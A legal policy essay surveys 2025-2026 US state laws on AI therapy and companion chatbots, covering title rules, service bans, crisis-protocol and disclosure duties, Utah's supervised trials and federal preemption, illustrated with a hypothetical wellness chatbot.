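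The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes the bill as clarifying that existing rules apply to AI companies. Describing it as a clarification could help licensing boards in other states, including Pennsylvania's, which has sued Character.AI under an older licensing law. If California only clarified its law, ordinary rules on professional titles may already have covered chatbots. A defendant would reply that legislators don't usually pass a law to do what an existing one already does.

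The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026) bars a "nonhuman entity, including an agent powered by artificial intelligence" from using titles such as doctor, physician, nurse or physician assistant. The list leaves out therapist, psychologist and counsellor, which companion characters often use. The bill puts the duty on the software and names no developer or operator. A corporation is also a nonhuman entity, which may let a board act against the company, but the bill contains no penalty. It has no exception for fiction, so read literally it would bar a chatbot from playing Dr Watson in a detective game.

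Tennessee's law took effect on 1 July 2026. According to LexBlog (2026), it forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". The law is less than a page long, but it is fairly dangerous for companies because private claimants can sue under it. Its weak point may be the phrase "to the public". A company could argue that a reply in a private chat is not a statement to the public, and that its public pages never called the chatbot a therapist.

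The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) restricts the words a company may use "in the advertising, interface, or outputs of an artificial intelligence system". They may not suggest that the output comes from a licensed therapist or is equivalent to a therapist's services, or represent that the system provides psychotherapy. They also may not lead a reasonable user to think that their data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. Consumer groups received a promise of secrecy from a therapist character on Character.AI, and this rule would let a state act on such a promise without arguing about whether the character was fictional. The General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), explains that a breach is an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

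Colorado exempts wellness tools such as journaling, coaching and breathing exercises if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. It exempts FDA-authorised products on the same two conditions. This is odd, because a product that the FDA had cleared to treat depression would not qualify, since it treats a mental disorder.

### Bans on the service itself

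Illinois wrote the ban that Rhode Island later copied almost word for word. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, "an individual, corporation, or entity may not provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly covers therapy through internet-based AI. Because it applies to anyone who offers therapy, a company cannot avoid it by calling itself a platform. After a hearing, the state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm. The act does not give users a right to sue.

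The act's definition of therapy is very broad. It covers services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health", and people use meditation apps to improve their mental health. But the act exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services".

That exemption makes the role disclaimer relevant again, because a company's statement that "this is self-help, not therapy" now bears on whether the act covers its product. A regulator can still argue that a product purports to offer therapy through what it does, or that a conversation is not "material" in the way a workbook is. But the exemption gives companies a new reason to choose their labels carefully.

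The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts both what AI providers can claim and what they can offer. It forbids a provider to indicate that its system, or any "avatar or embodiment" of it, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The mention of avatars suits companion characters well. The bill also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. That wording probably excludes ChatGPT, which OpenAI built for general use, even though people also confide in it. The state can seek up to $15,000 per violation.

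The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) uses the Illinois definition without the word "improve" and exempts tools that the FDA has cleared. A state office can investigate violations, but the act sets a fine only for breaching confidentiality, not for breaking the ban, so it is unclear what would follow an investigation.

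Vermont has stronger enforcement. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets both the attorney general and private parties sue a company under the state's Consumer Protection Act, and it has no exemption for self-help products. The definition may be a weakness, though, because it covers services provided through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a "final clinical determination". A company could argue that its chatbot talks to people but never makes a final determination. A court might answer that a chatbot makes one when it picks a treatment and starts delivering it.

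Maine's governor signed a similar ban on 13 April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Orrick notes exceptions for approved research and for AI that certain federal health agencies authorise. California may follow. In September, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported on a bill by Senator Steve Padilla that would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

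### When a therapist uses the platform's AI

Several of these laws also determine who is responsible for AI that a licensed therapist uses, which affects online therapy companies. BetterHelp's contract requires its therapists to use the platform's features, including its AI tools, as the company directs. In Illinois, a therapist may use AI only for support tasks such as scheduling or preparing notes, and must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". A therapist who follows the platform's instructions could therefore be responsible for software she did not choose or build.

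Rhode Island instead holds therapists responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but "not for vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". Colorado's new consumer rule likewise does not make therapists liable for defects attributable to the developer or deployer. This division seems fairer, since a therapist usually can't inspect the model. It also makes it harder for a platform to pass the blame to its contractors.

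When therapists in these three states need a client's consent to use AI on a recorded session, accepting general terms of use, such as those on a platform's sign-up page, does not count as consent.

### Duties that apply whatever the product is called

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law defines them by what they can do. The definition includes systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots and video game characters that can discuss only the game. The law has no general exemption for entertainment, so Character.AI's usual description of its product as entertainment would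 not exempt it.

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (AGORA, 2025) requires operators to issue a "clear and conspicuous notification" that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". Operators must also maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services. They must publish the protocol, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

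An injured user can claim actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This right to sue may matter more than the amount, because the user does not have to establish what a careful chatbot company would have done, as they would in a negligence case. The lack of a crisis protocol is itself the breach, though the user must still show that the breach caused an injury.

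New York's first AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. A stricter law for under-18s takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that it prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features and that the attorney general could seek damages, destruction of data or shutdown of the chatbot.

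Rhode Island adopted a crisis protocol and a three-hour notice in a separate law. Developers must also tell the attorney general each year how often their safety protocols activated, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026). These reports would supply some of the evidence about frequency that the cases against chatbot companies lack.

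Utah's House Bill 452, from 2025, covers only mental health chatbots. But a chatbot can qualify even if its maker never calls it one, if a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. This resembles the overall-impression test from consumer law, but Utah uses it to decide which products the law covers. The law requires the maker to disclose that the chatbot is not human, and it restricts advertising in the chat and the sale of users' health information.

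| Law | Whom it binds | How a wellness product might stay outside it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers | Use no protected title and imply no licensed human | Licensing boards |
| Delaware HB 191 | A "nonhuman entity" | Use none of the listed titles | Not stated in the bill |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Developers and deployers | Make no claim to act as a professional | Private claimants |
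| Colorado HB 26-1195 | Anyone who uses the forbidden words | Treat no disorder and disclose that it is no substitute for care | The state, through consumer protection law |
| Illinois act | Individuals and companies | Count as self-help that does not purport to be therapy | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | AI providers | Claim no professional care and avoid programming for it | State agency, up to $15,000 per violation |
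| Vermont Act 156 | Companies | Argue that it makes no therapeutic decisions | Attorney general and private claimants |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Be unable to sustain a relationship | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation |

### A wellness companion under each kind of law

Suppose a company sells Juniper, a chatbot it advertises as "a companion for calmer days". The company never uses the word "therapy" in its advertisements or the app. A user tells Juniper that since her mother died she has stopped seeing friends and sleeps badly. Juniper expresses sympathy, asks how long this has been going on, and draws up a week of small activities with a check-in every evening. Therapists use a similar technique to treat depression.

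The company has probably not broken California's title rule, because Juniper has claimed no title or licence. If the user asked whether a real counsellor was helping her and Juniper answered yes, that reply alone could violate the rule. To comply, the company mainly has to stop its model from giving that answer.

The Illinois ban is much harder to apply. Juniper is meant to improve the user's mental health, and no licensed person takes part, so it fits the definition of therapy. The company would rely on the self-help exemption and cite its advertisements. The regulator would cite the conversation, in which Juniper asked about symptoms, made a plan for one person and followed up. A printed workbook with the same plan would clearly be exempt. Either side could win, and the company would not know which until after a hearing.

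California's companion law almost certainly covers Juniper, despite the wellness label, because Juniper keeps up a relationship with users from one evening to the next. The company must have a crisis protocol and, if users could mistake Juniper for a person, notify them that it is an AI. But the law doesn't regulate the quality of advice, so if the company meets these requirements, it has not broken the law even if Juniper's plan is bad for someone with the user's condition.

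### How companies and critics have responded

Courts have had little time to interpret most of the therapy laws. Maine's took effect on 29 July and Colorado's on 12 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Companies responded to the earlier Illinois ban within weeks. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that Slingshot AI had blocked its app Ash in Illinois and was urging people who downloaded it to write to their legislators. Slingshot complained that the law had barred apps like Ash but not general chatbots. Another company, Earkick, changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

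The self-help exemption encourages changes of wording like Earkick's. The new wording may do some good, because a user who reads "self care" is less likely to expect a counsellor, but a company can adopt it without changing the chatbot.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) offers some evidence for this, finding that people who used Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, improved more than people on a waiting list. But staff monitored those conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat. The trial supports exempting products with evidence behind them much better than leaving every chatbot unregulated. Vermont and Rhode Island already exempt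 research, but Nevada's ban does not.

### A compulsory notice as a new shield

The "not human" notice could help companies that want to deny responsibility. A regulator can call a company's own disclaimer self-serving, but if a legislature required the notice, the company can argue that it told users exactly what the state thought they needed to know.

Maine has come close to writing that defence into law. The Maine Legislature's *Communications with Consumers via Artificial Intelligence* (2025) bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human "unless the consumer is notified in a clear and conspicuous manner". A business that gives this notice can rely on it to answer a claim that the chatbot passed as human, even if the chatbot seems human afterwards.

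The notice, repeated every three hours, also corrects only the mistaken belief that the character is human. A user may know that a psychiatrist character is software and still believe that doctors tested it, that the state approved it or that the conversation is confidential.

Compulsory health warnings similarly became part of the US tobacco industry's defence. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets and later barred states from adding their own requirements for advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that this blocked claims that a tobacco company should have put more warnings in its advertisements, but not claims over fraud or broken promises.

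California has partly removed this defence. Companies' duties under its companion law are "cumulative" and do not relieve them of other legal obligations, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. A company therefore can't claim immunity because it displayed the notice, but it can still show the notice to a jury as evidence of what a reasonable user would have believed. Legislators could limit the defence further by requiring a truthful answer whenever a user asks about a chatbot's qualifications or confidentiality.

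### Companies that accept a role

Utah has also tried letting companies take on a defined role under supervision. Cooley describes the state's agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, under which the company operates on agreed terms in exchange for regulatory flexibility. Under Utah's law, such an agreement can give a company time to fix a violation before being penalised, or reduce its fines. In return, the state learns the product's purpose before anything goes wrong.

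The state's trial with Doctronic goes further, because the AI itself renews prescriptions. Politico reported in January 2026 that the trial covered about 190 common drugs but not painkillers or ADHD medication, and that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI. This is notable because companies usually deny a professional role partly to avoid malpractice claims.

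Doctronic still describes itself as unlicensed and not practising medicine. If a renewal injured someone, a court would have to decide how that disclaimer fits with the insurance and the agreement. Another problem with the agreements is that the state and the company negotiate the leniency without the patient, who bears the risk. Officials who recruited a company also have some interest in its success, which is one reason to take the medical board's objections to the trial seriously.

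Still, reviewing 250 renewals in each class would show how often the AI makes a mistake that a doctor would have caught, which title rules and notices do not show.

### The federal challenge

On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". According to Cooley, under the order the Justice Department is to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department is to review "onerous" ones, and the White House is to propose legislation overriding those that conflict with the order's policy. The order does not itself cancel any state law.

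The laws on therapy and companion chatbots are harder to challenge under the order than some other state AI laws. The order exempts child-safety laws from the proposed legislation, and this exemption would protect much of New York's new statute. The order also directs the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". A false licence number isn't truthful, so the title rules look safe from that argument. A service ban is more vulnerable to it, because the ban could stop a chatbot from giving accurate advice.

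Without a new federal statute, the Justice Department would also have to base its lawsuits on existing law. It could argue that state rules burden interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of certain pork even though farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. Becker's Behavioral Health notes that the therapy bans rely mostly on the states' power to license mental health professionals, which is one of their more secure powers. A company might do better with a free-speech challenge based on *Chiles v. Salazar*, which it could bring without the federal government's help.

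The order does not seem to have discouraged the states. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that some were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning. All five of the 2026 therapy laws came after the order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in late October 2026 Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI itself.

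### One national rule or many

The case for a national rule is mostly about cost. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the result as complex and increasingly fragmented. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, notes that Georgia's law covers chatbots built into other platforms, which earlier proposals did not. OpenAI can pay lawyers to keep track of state laws, but the maker of an app like Juniper may find it cheaper to leave a state, and some of the people who lose the app could be unable to get a therapist.

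Some of the variation among state laws is also hard to justify. A regulator's ability to ask whether someone "specifically programmed" the chatbot does not make a depressed person in Nevada safer than one in Tennessee. And if every state wrote its own notice, users would see so many warnings that they would read none of them.

However, the conduct duties already overlap a good deal. New York and Rhode Island both require a notice every three hours, and a company that builds a proper crisis protocol for California has done most of the work needed to comply with the other states' laws. The states are also trying different approaches, and nobody knows yet which will work. Rhode Island's reports and Utah's reviewed prescriptions should produce evidence that Congress could use, and a single early national rule would have prevented that.

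The effect of the national rule depends largely on which state rules it would replace. Federal medical privacy law sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. A chatbot law on that model could set one notice and one crisis protocol for companies to build, while letting each state decide who may call themselves a therapist. A law that overrode state rules and required only a notice would be much worse for users. Chatbot companies could then argue, as tobacco companies did, that Congress had settled what they had to tell people, and injured users might lose the right to sue that California now gives them.
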